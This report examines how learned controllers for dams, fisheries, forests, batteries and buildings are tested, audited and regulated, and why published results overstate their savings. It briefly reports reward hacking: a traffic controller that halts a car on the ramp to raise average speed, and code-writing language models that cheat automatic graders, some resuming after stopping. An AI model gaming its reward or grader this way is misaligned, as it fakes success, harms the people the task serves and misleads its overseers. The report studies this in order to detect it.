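A test can miss a side effect that falls on a neighbouring system. Suppose a data-centre controller slows its fans by 10%, which cuts their power from 100 kilowatts to 73, but the chillers have to draw 30 kilowatts more to make up for the lost airflow. A test that meters only the fans records a saving, so the test has to meter the whole building to show that total power use rose by 3 kilowatts. Extending the test to the power station would show how much CO2 those 3 kilowatts cause in the hours when the building draws them.

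Each time researchers widen the boundary of an analysis, they add assumptions, which get weaker the further the boundary is from the controller. Engineers can calculate a chiller's power use from its specifications, but estimating how cheap batteries will affect which power stations companies build requires guesses about decades of investment. The error in such a guess can be larger than the controller's effect. Researchers can at least widen the boundary in steps and publish the result at each one, so that readers can see where the estimated effect switches between benefit and harm, and how much they must assume to accept that change.

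Tests can also miss costs by stopping too early. In the earlier forest example, a controller trained on 50-year episodes felled the stand at 50 years, although waiting until 77 would have scored better on its own reward. A 50-year test includes only one felling, on the last day. If the policy responds to the stand's age, a 500-year test would show it felling every 50 years, with an average standing volume of 71 cubic metres of wood per hectare, compared with 131 under a policy that waits until 77.

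Long simulations can reveal slow declines that short ones miss. In the three-species sea model described earlier, one predator declines by 42% over a century but by only 10% in the first 20 years, which is easy to mistake for noise. The walleye simulations ran for 1,000 years so that each would include about 25 exceptional years, which Montealegre-Mora and colleagues judged to be enough.

If a long run includes a forest stand older than any in the controller's training, the controller may act almost at random. A bad result then reflects a gap in training rather than harm that the reward leaves out. Retraining with longer episodes distinguishes between the two explanations. The simulator may also be less reliable over 500 years than over 50, because soils, climate and prices will depart from the simulated conditions.

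### Testing in models the controller has never seen

A controller can learn the quirks of its simulator, so researchers also test it in a different one. The easiest such test changes only the data. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) includes a "robustness test" that runs heating and cooling controllers in weather they did not train on.

Changing the simulator itself is a more demanding test. Liebeskind and colleagues trained their heat-pump controllers on a fast copy of a standard building simulator and tested them on the original. The two simulators agreed to within 0.054 degrees in room temperature and 0.13% in energy over an episode, which shows that the controllers didn't exploit errors in the copy. But the copy reproduces the original's physics, so this test cannot reveal anything the original omits.

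Fisheries scientists have developed this idea furthest, in management strategy evaluation, their usual way of comparing harvest rules. The full method has four steps:

1. Scientists build several *operating models*, each a simulator of a different but plausible sea. Fish may grow quickly in one and slowly in another.
2. In each model they simulate the whole yearly cycle, including a survey with errors, the calculation of a quota, and a fleet that may not follow it exactly.
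3. They run every candidate rule many times in every model.
4. They compare the rules on measures that fishers, managers and other interested people helped to choose, such as average catch, stability and the risk of a very small stock.

This example shows what the extra models add by comparing a rule that takes 15% of the stock each year with one that takes 10%. As before, the sea can support 100,000 tonnes of fish, but nobody is sure of the growth rate r. The table shows the level at which the stock settles and the yearly catch, both in tonnes.

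| Operating model | Stock, 15% rule | Catch, 15% rule | Stock, 10% rule | Catch, 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 50,000 | 7,500 | 66,700 | 6,670 |
| r = 0.2 | 25,000 | 3,750 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| r = 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 16,700 | 1,670 |

If scientists test only with r = 0.3, the 15% rule catches 830 tonnes a year more than the 10% rule. In the other two models, the 15% rule catches less when r is 0.2 and wipes out the stock when r is 0.12. If seabirds need at least 40,000 tonnes of fish, the 15% rule leaves enough for them in one of the three models, and the 10% rule does in two.

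A learned controller can be one of the candidates in this comparison. The four simulated fisheries that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues built were not a full evaluation of this kind, because they assumed that the manager counts every population exactly and that the fleet carries out each quota perfectly. A set of operating models would vary both assumptions. The walleye study does simulate survey errors, but it scores policies with three simple formulas. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues explain that consulting the people affected was outside the walleye study's scope.

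The method would suit the other two sectors well. For a battery, the operating models could be grids with different power stations on the margin. The same trading raises emissions on a coal grid and cuts them on one with surplus wind, so a test on either alone would mislead. For a dam, the models could be wet, average and dry decades, each simulated hour by hour. Foresters could train a controller on the growth model that groups trees by size and test it on the more detailed one. They could also vary how often fires occur, since a planting policy that looks safe with one fire in 5,000 years may not be safe with one in 100.

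Agreeing on the measures beforehand may be as useful as the extra models because it brings in people who lose when something goes wrong, such as anglers below a dam. They are likely to name harms that an engineer would leave out.

Management strategy evaluation can only reveal effects that its operating models include. The same team usually writes all the models, so they can all omit the same species. If none includes skates, the evaluation will show no difference between the 10% rule and the 15% rule in their effect on skates.

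### Testing at several levels of training

A controller that does no harm when it is small or half-trained may do harm when it is larger or trained for longer. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) demonstrated this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained controllers on them, and also scored the controllers on the true objective. They made the controllers more capable mainly by making the neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger.

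| Task | Flawed rewards tested | Lowered the true score | Did so abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the controller drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway could drive faster, but the people on the ramp never got to work. Tests of only the small networks would have missed this behavior, and the trend across their sizes would not have predicted it.

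Some omissions did no harm. The true traffic objective also penalises acceleration, partly to reduce carbon emissions, but giving this penalty too little weight in the reward did not lower the true score.

The abrupt changes appeared when Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network. They varied the length of training only in the Atari game, where the true score rose at first and then fell. Their results therefore support testing small, medium and large networks more strongly than testing the same network at several stages of training, though saving copies during training takes little extra work.

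They also tried to detect bad policies without knowing the true score, by measuring how differently a policy acts from a smaller one that people had checked. Their detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the task and the measure, compared with 50% for guessing. None did well on all the tasks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reuses three of these tasks and may explain part of the difficulty. It finds that the situations a policy brings about are a better sign of trouble than its individual actions. In a fishery, for example, taking 20% of the stock each year looks similar to taking 15%, but if r is 0.3, the stock settles at 33,000 tonnes instead of 50,000.

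The same work finds that every flawed reward it tested was correlated with the true reward under an ordinary policy. Checking a reward against the old controller's records would therefore not have revealed the flaw, so the check has to use the trained controller's own behaviour.

Newer evidence on timing comes from language models, which differ greatly from systems that manage dams and fisheries. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to write code in 325 runs and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts cheated the automatic grader. Runs with identical settings reached that point at different times, and models that cheated more at first did not always reach it sooner. Estimates of the typical timing from five real runs were off by 24% on average. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that stop cheating for a while and then start again, which happens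 sooner when honest solutions earn less reward.

If physical controllers behave at all like this, finding no side effects in one test of one trained copy proves little. Testing several independent training runs, each at several stages, would be safer, and five runs may be too few. Even thorough testing covers only the network sizes and training lengths that researchers tried, so an operator who later installs a larger network or lets the controller keep learning during operation needs to test again.

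### Alternating controllers on real equipment

Field trials can reveal costs missing from simulators. The simplest trial compares this year's controller with last year's, but weather, prices and tenants also change between years. A *switchback* trial avoids much of this problem by alternating two controllers on the same equipment and comparing results from the periods when each was running. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) traces the method to a 1941 study that alternated dairy cows' diets to see how milk yield responded.

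Luo and colleagues tested a learned cooling-plant controller in a switchback trial, alternating it daily with the existing rules. They grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences. The savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, so a short summer trial could have missed most of the benefit, and a short autumn trial could have exaggerated it.

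With a water meter and an hourly record of marginal emissions, the same design would also show how much extra water the energy savings required and how much CO2 they avoided. Wear on the machines is harder to attribute to either controller, because both run the same compressor.

The main difficulty is *carry-over*, in which one controller's actions affect the other's results. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after every handover to limit it. If the previous controller's influence starts at 10% of energy use and halves every two hours, it distorts the day's average by 1.2%, and dropping two hours cuts this to 0.7%. In a heavy building where the influence halves only every 12 hours, the distortion is 5.4%, and dropping two hours only cuts it to 5.0%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) ran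 a learned controller in an occupied house. A daily switchback would work badly there because the heated floors respond slowly.

Stored energy causes a similar error. If a learned battery controller ends each of its days with 4 MWh less in the battery than it started with, the conventional controller has to buy that energy the next day. If that energy comes from coal at 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, 3.6 tonnes count against the wrong controller. Dropping two hours of data won't help if the battery recharges overnight, so the analyst has to include the change in stored energy in each day's result.

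Running a longer trial reduces the error from carry-over only slowly. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* shows that the error of a simple switchback comparison shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the trial's length. Halving it therefore takes a trial at least eight times as long, compared with four times for error from ordinary random noise. Dropping data after each handover and using a corrected average both help considerably. Frequent switching cancels out slow changes such as the weather, but it leaves more of each period under the previous controller's influence. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, find that the best schedule depends on the size of the carry-over and on how strongly the noise is correlated from one period to the next.

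A switchback trial, which alternates between two controllers, can miss damage that builds up. Suppose a learned dam controller dries out the riverbed on alternate days and kills insects that need a year to recover. The insects are still dead on the days when the old controller runs, so the insect counts are equally low under both controllers.

### Comparing sites before and after the change

Slow damage calls for a comparison between places. A *before-after-control-impact* study measures a site that gets the new controller and a similar site that doesn't, both before and after the change. The estimated effect is

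(impact after − impact before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose a river below a dam had 40 young trout per 100 metres before a learned controller took over and has 25 afterwards, while a similar river without the controller fell from 50 to 45 in the same years. The controller's estimated effect is (25 − 40) − (45 − 50), or −10 trout per 100 metres. Looking only at the dammed river would give a loss of 15, and comparing the two rivers only after the change would give a loss of 20. The estimate assumes that both rivers would have changed by the same amount without the controller, which is more believable with several control rivers than with one.

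Ecologists have used this design to study felling, though not to test a learned controller. In the Hubbard Brook forest in New Hampshire, they measured the streams in neighbouring valleys for several years and then, in the winter of 1965–66, felled every tree in one valley. They used the earlier relationship between its stream and the neighbouring ones to predict what the stream would have done with the trees still standing. In the first year the stream carried about 39% more water than predicted, and its nitrate concentration rose about fortyfold. The ecologists also sprayed herbicide to stop regrowth, so the treatment was harsher than a commercial clear-cut. The forest simulators used to train learned controllers do not model streams, so no test inside them could have shown either change.

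The stream responded within a year or two. Fish and birds can take much longer, and their numbers vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose the gap between two rivers' trout counts varies by 30% from year to year. Researchers would then need about 6 years of counts before the change and 6 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the trout. To detect a 20% loss, they would need about 35 years on each side, so a decline of that size could go undetected for decades.

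A study can be shorter if it uses more sites, and Alberta's walleye lakes are already close to what such a study needs. Managers survey the lakes with nets by a standard method, so they have records from before any change, and they set each lake's quota separately. They could use a learned policy to set quotas for ten lakes chosen at random and keep the other twenty as controls. At the rate assumed in the simulations, the ten lakes would together have two or three of the exceptional year classes that the learned trophy policy waits for in ten years. That would be enough to check whether the policy behaves as it did in the simulator, but not to measure how often it goes wrong.

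## How is such a controller audited before and after it is put to use?

In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether a controller harms anything its reward leaves out and whether the operator would notice. Chapman and colleagues recommend that the people with most at stake audit environmental controllers, but no regulator or standards body seems to have published a procedure for these audits. The steps below combine the tests and limits already described with documentation methods that researchers have proposed for other learning systems.

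### The steps of an audit

The auditor first lists what the controller could affect, preferably before reading the reward function, because the developers' choices tend to shape what a reader looks for. For a dam, the list would include the fish, insects and riverside plants down to the point where tributaries restore the flow, the power stations that respond when the dam generates less, and the people who fish or draw water downstream. The auditor then sorts the entries by where they appear.

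| The entry appears in | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| The reward | Checks that its weight is large enough to change the controller's behaviour |
| The simulator, but not the reward | Records it as an unrewarded measure in every test |
| Neither | Arranges field measurements |

Next, the auditor reads the reward in the code, since a published description can omit terms or weights. The auditor also converts the discount factor into calendar time. If a dam's controller acts once an hour with a discount factor of 0.99, damage a week later counts 18% as much as damage now, and damage a month later counts less than 0.1%. A penalty for insects that die off over a month would then hardly affect the controller, even though the reward includes it.

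The auditor checks what reward the controller receives for the trees or fish that remain when the episode ends, and whether ending the episode early penalizes a collapse that would go unpunished in reality. The controller's observations can also leave out a harm. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors cover only the road surface, which shifts the burden of avoiding an accident onto pedestrians. A quota controller that never receives a seabird count similarly shifts a burden onto the birds.

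Independent tests come next and use the designs from the previous section. The auditor should choose some of the scenarios and keep them secret until the tests are over, so that nobody can tune the controller to pass them. A checksum of the network file, which changes if anyone alters the network, lets the auditor confirm later that the operator installed the version that passed.

Before the controller starts work, the operator and auditor agree on thresholds at which a conventional rule takes over, and on who may override them. The operator then logs every observation and action, the measures left out of the reward, and what the previous controller would have done. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, which would take up about 100 megabytes at a kilobyte each, so storage space is no reason to log less.

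The audit has to be repeated after any retraining and whenever the surroundings change. The controller itself causes some of those changes, an effect that Lambert and colleagues call *exogenous feedback*. In their example, a news recommender rewarded for clicks leads editors to write more sensational headlines. For a battery, the equivalent might be fifty other owners installing the same software. Together, their batteries would move the prices that each controller learned to treat as fixed, and an audit of a single battery would no longer apply.

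### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a six-section document that could hold the results of such an audit. Earlier formats, such as the *model card*, describe a trained model at one moment, while a Reward Report is meant to be updated for as long as the system runs.

One published example is a hypothetical controller at a real motorway exit on the border of Oakland and Berkeley, California. It advises self-driving cars on lanes and speeds to smooth out stop-and-go traffic.

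| Section | What it records | In the traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Caltrans, the state transport department, runs it |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, the *oversight metrics* outside it, and known failures | The reward counts speed, collisions and following distance; oversight metrics include vehicles per hour |
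| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who else it affects, and how they can contest it | Oakland and Berkeley can contest its performance every six weeks |
| Implementation | The weights on the reward terms, what the simulator leaves out, the algorithm and the data | The simulator covers 800 metres of motorway and one exit |
| Evaluation | Tests before use, and how far they apply to the real system | The standard to beat is the average traffic before the controller |
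| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what forces an early update, and a log of changes | Any collision or near miss triggers a review |

The harm in the example is an environmental side effect. Three months after the controller starts work, officials report that it is holding back diesel vehicles near the exit. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward alone, because accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased. Six weeks later they note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit and change nothing. Four weeks later, the cities call an emergency meeting because residents around neighbouring Emeryville are complaining about diesel vehicles in their streets, which have brought much more noise and slightly more air pollution. The officials find the cause by reading the change log, and they set up a taskforce to recommend a remedy.

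The change log worked, since it linked the complaints to the controller within one meeting. But nobody had set a threshold for diesel traffic, so the fall that officials recorded in May had no consequence until June. Emeryville also had no seat at the six-weekly meetings, and its streets lay outside the simulated 800 metres. An auditor who had started from a list of nearby residents might have caught both omissions. The example also miscounts the number of 0.2-second steps in an hour as 1,800, when there are 18,000. Gilbert and colleagues invented the case, so it illustrates how the format should work but is not evidence that it does.

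No operator of a power, fishery or forest controller appears to have published a Reward Report. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), the white paper that introduced the idea, discusses energy infrastructure, but the four examples in the later paper are a chatbot, a film recommender, a game-playing program and the motorway exit. The organisers held a workshop in June 2022 to produce more examples and refine the format. In January 2026 the project's website was still advertising for interns to help build it out, and it named no company or agency that used the format, though some may use it privately.

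Medical researchers are also still at the proposal stage. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) suggests an "evidence card" that lists every reward component, its scale and timing, and who helped choose it. For systems that divide a limited resource, the card would also list the shared budget and how the recipients affect one another. A fishery card could use the same entry for a stock that several fleets share.

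### Who can refuse access

An auditor needs different kinds of access for different questions, and different people control them.

| Access to | What it allows | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The river, forest or fishing boats | Measuring effects that the simulator omits | Landowner or operator |
| The log of actions | Linking damage to particular decisions | Operator |
| The controller, run on inputs the auditor chooses | Testing rare states, such as a nearly empty sea | Developer |
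| The reward code and the simulator | Finding omissions and adding new measures | Developer |
| Training records and saved copies | Repeating the tests on other training runs | Developer |

With only the first two, an auditor can find damage after it happens but can't test for it beforehand.

The published Reward Reports show that outsiders may be unable to learn many details about a system. Meta's designers helped with the chatbot report, but it gives no schedule for retraining the model. The report on DeepMind's game-playing program describes the flow of training data as poorly documented. Chapman and colleagues expect similar trouble if agencies rely on proprietary platforms. They recommend that automated environmental decisions run on open-source software, with records of how developers tuned and trained the system.

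An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract. A government that sets fishing quotas can refuse to buy a controller it cannot inspect, and an authority that licenses a dam could require access to the controller as a condition of the permit. A battery owner may need no such permit for electricity-trading software, so an auditor would probably depend on the owner's voluntary cooperation.

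### Who defines the problem, and who answers for a collapsed stock

Chapman and colleagues describe three kinds of power that developers can gain, adapting a scheme by the political theorist Steven Lukes. *Decision-making power* belongs to whoever writes the reward, who might count tonnes of fish but not seabirds. *Agenda-setting power* is control over which rewards and simulators anyone considers. *World-making power* is the ability to shape what people take for granted by choosing the states, actions and rules of the simulated world. A manager who has only used a model with one fish species and one yearly quota may stop considering seabirds or the option of closing an area to fishing.

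The list of actions a controller can choose from matters especially because a forecast doesn't need one. Chapman and colleagues contrast climate projections, which leave open what a government should do, with a controller for a simulated planet that can choose only among a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and nature protection. A company that supplied such a system would have a financial interest in which actions were listed, even if elected politicians made the final choice.

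They concede that this problem is older than reinforcement learning, since those who already make decisions also decide which version of the environment counts. But they argue that people can't question a learned policy as easily as a conventional model. Giving a policy data on predators, water temperature and other fleets makes it more capable of protecting the ecosystem but also harder to interpret.

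If a stock collapses under a learned policy, the developer, the agency that adopted it and the official who approved the quota could blame one another. Chapman and colleagues point out that a negligence claim requires foreseeable harm. A developer could argue that the policy kept changing as it met new data, so outside forces caused the bad quotas. That defence is weaker if the developer froze the policy before use.

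An audit also affects what counts as foreseeable. If the audit file records a test in which the predator collapsed, the developer and the agency cannot easily claim that they did not foresee a collapse. Both therefore have a reason not to run the test, which is an argument for making it compulsory. In US federal fisheries, people remain formally responsible in any case, because the Magnuson-Stevens Act bars regional councils from setting catch limits above those their scientific committees recommend, and a learned policy could only advise these bodies.

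### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on *high-risk* systems. These include safety components used in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The text adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that switches power lines to prevent blackouts could well qualify, while one that trades a battery's energy for profit probably would not. A dam's controller might qualify when it operates the flood gates but not when it schedules evening power sales.

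The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including energy, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments may also have changed some details of the 2024 text.

Under that text, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and the definition includes serious harm to the environment. This sounds like the duty that environmental side effects call for, but it has several gaps:

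- It covers only high-risk systems, so a battery trader would probably have nothing to report.
- It refers to an "incident or malfunctioning", and a controller that raises emissions while working as designed may be neither.
- Providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.
- The required risk assessment covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not name the environment.

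Providers of these energy systems also assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand documents, test data and sometimes source code, but the Act does not give anglers or campaign groups that right. Operators must keep logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for investigating a decline that takes several breeding seasons.

The Act's high-risk list includes neither fishing quotas nor felling decisions. AI that keeps a forestry vehicle safe could come under the Act's product rules, but these don't cover the choice of which trees to fell. Canada's federal government comes closer, because it requires an impact assessment for automated decision systems and considers ecosystem sustainability alongside effects on people when grading them. A human must make the final decision for systems in the two highest grades. A federal agency that used a controller to allocate fish might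 have to comply, but the rule would not apply to Alberta's walleye lakes, which the province manages.

Gilbert and colleagues note that environmental impact assessment, which offered a way to regulate industries with more expertise than the government, inspired assessments of algorithms. In the EU, environmental impact assessment applies to projects such as a large new dam. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about Brussels Airport, that renewing an operating permit without physical changes to the site is not a project. Installing new control software on an existing dam would therefore probably not need an assessment, even if the software changed the river's flow every day.

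Under EU rules for protected nature sites, the European Court of Justice held in 2004 that yearly licences for mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea need an assessment, and that authorities may grant them only if it is beyond reasonable scientific doubt that the fishing will not harm the site. The same test would apply to a catch that a learned controller proposed.

EU environmental liability rules also partly settle who is responsible, by holding the operator liable. In a 2017 case about an Austrian hydropower plant whose rapid changes in water level had allegedly stranded young fish, the EU Court of Justice held that a permit does not automatically exempt such damage and that people with fishing rights can ask for a review. A dam operator could hardly avoid liability by blaming its software. The rules protect listed species and habitats, which usually excludes commercial fish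 stocks, so there might be nobody liable if a cod stock collapsed.

### An audit record for a quota controller

The following record is invented. It uses the three-species sea described earlier, where boats catch X and Y but not their predator, Z. Under the old quota rule, Z has held steady at about 0.6.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Could affect | X, Y and Z; skates caught in the same nets; the seabed; two fishing ports; a neighbouring country's fleet |
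| Reward | Tonnes of X and Y; a penalty if any of the three species falls to 0.05 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 a year, so a catch in 50 years counts 61% as much as one now |
| Episode | 200 years; ends at a near-extinction, which a real fishery would not |
| Observations | Yearly surveys of X and Y, and a yearly count of Z |
| In neither reward nor simulator | Skates, the seabed, the neighbouring fleet |
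| Independent tests | 3,000 runs in each of four simulated seas; Z fell below 0.42 within 50 years in 1%, 2%, 4% and 22% of runs, the last where Y breeds slowly |
| Decision | Approved for three years as advice to a manager, who signs every quota |
| Field measurements | Observers count skates on one fishing trip in ten |
| Food trigger | If X + 1.1Y is below 1 in two surveys running, the manager halves both quotas |
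| Predator trigger | If the three-year average of Z is below 0.42, both fisheries close |
| Yearly log | Survey results, quota advised, quota set, quota under the old rule, Z, skates caught |
| New audit | After three years, or earlier after retraining, a change of fishing gear or any trigger |

The predator trigger has to allow for counting errors. Suppose a yearly count of Z is typically off by 20%. If the true value stays at 0.6, a single count will fall below 0.42 in about 7% of years, which would close the fishery needlessly. Averaging three counts cuts the typical error to 12% and the chance of a false alarm to about 0.5% a year.

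The average is slow to respond, however. If the controller runs X and Y down to 0.3 each, Z shrinks by 3.7% a year and the predator trigger acts in year 11, still much sooner than the penalty in the reward, which would not apply until about year 66. By year 11, Z has fallen to 0.40. Even if X and Y then recovered at once to 0.7 each, Z would need another nine years to return to 0.6.

The food trigger acts in year 2, when Z has lost only 7%, because in this simulator Z shrinks whenever X + 1.1Y is below 1. But the real predator's threshold may differ. If it is 1.2, a controller that holds the sum at 1.05 will never set off the food trigger, and Z will shrink by 1.5% a year until the predator trigger acts in year 25. The yearly count of Z is the only measurement in the record that could reveal this mistake, so the agency would have to keep paying for it even when the controller seemed to be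 doing well.

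## Do published studies overstate the successes?

Published studies of learned controllers probably overstate the savings, though nobody can yet say by how much. They also report few environmental side effects, largely because most don't measure them. The best measurements of this kind of bias come from other fields, and the closest evidence on controllers comes from heating and cooling in buildings.

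### Four ways a bad result can disappear

- *Nobody measures the harm.* A battery study records profit and not CO2.
- *The team measures the harm but leaves it out of the paper.* Statisticians call this *outcome reporting bias*. A team might log both water and electricity at a cooling plant and report only the one that fell.
- *The whole study stays unpublished.* This is *publication bias* in the strict sense.
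- *The comparison is weak.* If the existing rule emits 100 tonnes of CO2, a well-tuned rule would emit 80 and the learned controller emits 90, the paper can truthfully report a 10% cut. Against the tuned rule, the controller raises emissions by 12.5%.

These effects add up. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, 20 raise emissions and three teams in ten record emissions, so 6 harmful trials and 24 harmless ones have a figure. If half of the 6 teams with harmful results leave the figure out, and half of the remaining 3 studies are never published, a reader finds one or two harmful trials. If all 24 harmless figures are published, the reader would put the rate of harm at about 6%, when it is really 20%.

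Dropping figures and studies because they look bad makes the published research overstate the successes. If teams decide what to record before they know the result, missing emissions measurements only shrink the sample.

### How selection inflates a small saving

Suppose a controller truly saves 2% of a building's energy, and each trial measures the saving with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 4 percentage points. Only statistically significant gains reach print, which means estimates at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 7.84%. To get there, a trial has to overshoot the truth by 1.46 standard errors, and about 7% of trials do. The average published saving is

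true saving + standard error × φ(1.46) / (1 − Φ(1.46))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it. This gives 2 + 4 × 1.905, or 9.6%, nearly five times the truth.

| True saving | Standard error, points | Share of trials published | Average published saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| 2% | 4 | 7% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 2 | 17% | 5.0% |
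| 2% | 1 | 52% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 4 | 71% | 12.0% |

A controller that saves nothing and one that saves 2% look almost the same in published results, and the difference shows only in how many trials went unpublished. The exaggeration is smaller when trials are more precise or the true effect is large. For a controller that actually saves 10%, selective publication overstates the savings by only 2 percentage points.

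Selecting trials for publication by their energy savings also biases the published estimates of side effects. A mild spell during a trial lowers both energy use and emissions, so the random errors in the two are linked. Suppose a controller shifts demand to dirtier hours and truly raises emissions by 1%. Suppose the estimated change in emissions also has a standard error of 4 points, and its errors have a correlation of −0.5 with those in the saving. Even if every paper reported its emissions honestly, the average change in emissions among the published trials would be 1 − 0.5 × 4 × 1.905, or −2.8%, where 1.905 is the average error in the published savings, measured in standard errors.

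### Evidence from other fields

The most thorough count of reported successes comes from fluid dynamics. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They found 82 articles, of which 76 claimed that machine learning beat the standard method, 4 reported that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

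They then checked whether each of the 76 winning comparisons was fair, using two rules. The first is that the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. The second is that the standard method must be efficient for that equation. Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule, and the articles with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons against a stronger baseline, and the standard method won seven of them. One well-known method went from about a thousand times faster than the standard method to seven times faster, and another went from 24 times faster to ten times slower.

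McGreivy and Hakim looked separately for suppressed bad results, because weak baselines don't prove that anyone suppressed them. They examined 60 articles on a type of neural network that researchers already know to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only 5 of the 60 mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned either anywhere. By comparison, 61 of the 76 articles that reported a win mentioned one or the other in the abstract. If the 60 teams knew their method was slower, as McGreivy and Hakim assume, this is outcome reporting bias on a large scale.

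One limit of the study is that McGreivy and Hakim judged the baselines themselves, though they counted an article as passing when they were unsure, which makes 79% a cautious figure. They mostly chose highly cited articles to repeat, so the seven-in-ten result may not hold for the rest. They describe their case for reporting bias as evidence rather than proof.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha took a more mathematical approach in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024). They started from an oddity in studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders, where the reported accuracy falls as the number of patients rises. More data should not make a properly trained model worse. In their model, a team with n patients observes

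accuracy = A + αnᵝ + random error

where A is the best accuracy that unlimited data would allow, and α and β are negative, so accuracy climbs towards A. The random error shrinks as 1/√n. Its average is above zero and shrinks at the same rate, because teams that keep adjusting a model against the same test data end up flattering it. Finally, a team publishes only if its accuracy passes a threshold.

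In one case simulated by Saidi and colleagues, true accuracy is about 72% with 50 patients and 77% with 1,000. If teams published only accuracies above 80%, the published averages would be about 85% and 81%, so the smaller studies would look better. Saidi and colleagues' method estimates the curve of true accuracy against sample size from published figures, allowing for the missing low results, and it recovered the curve well in simulations.

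On real studies the method did less well. They compared their estimates of A with later large studies of three disorders:

| Disorder | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study | Patients and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

For autism, even the corrected estimate was too optimistic. The model also doesn't apply directly to controllers, because it assumes a percentage accuracy and a sample size, and a quota policy has neither.

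Newer work mostly relies on the same counts. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim along with an older survey by Fanelli, who found that the share of papers across the sciences with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods that save computation in machine learning, instead compares how often papers with a named journal or conference and preprints report an improvement, after adjusting for scale and year. If editors favour positive results, the rate should be higher in the first group. Researchers could fairly easily run this test on papers about learned controllers, but it would miss studies that were never released.

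### What the reviews of learned control have counted

No one seems to have estimated publication bias in research on learned control in energy. Reviews have instead counted the conditions that allow it, mostly for buildings.

The most common problem is that researchers test their controllers only in simulation. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies included a test in a real building. A later review limited to studies since 2019, *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings*, puts the share at 23%. The higher figure may not reflect progress, because reviewers choose which studies to include. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a broad keyword search and found 16 reinforcement-learning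 papers with a field test and 638 without one, a share of about 2%. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes the same pattern for connected devices more widely, including those used to regulate river flow.

Simulation makes selective reporting easier, because a team can change the reward weights and rerun a simulated year overnight, and readers see only the last version. When Darmstadt's researchers moved to real equipment, they had a fixed three days and published a disappointing result.

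Other researchers often can't check the simulated results either. *Data-driven Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Building Energy Management* (2021) found most of the building studies hard to reproduce. It also warned of unfair comparisons, since some teams compared their controller with a fixed temperature setting and others with a basic learned controller. According to *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), reinforcement-learning papers in general often omit training settings that strongly affect performance, and teams that release code often stop maintaining it.

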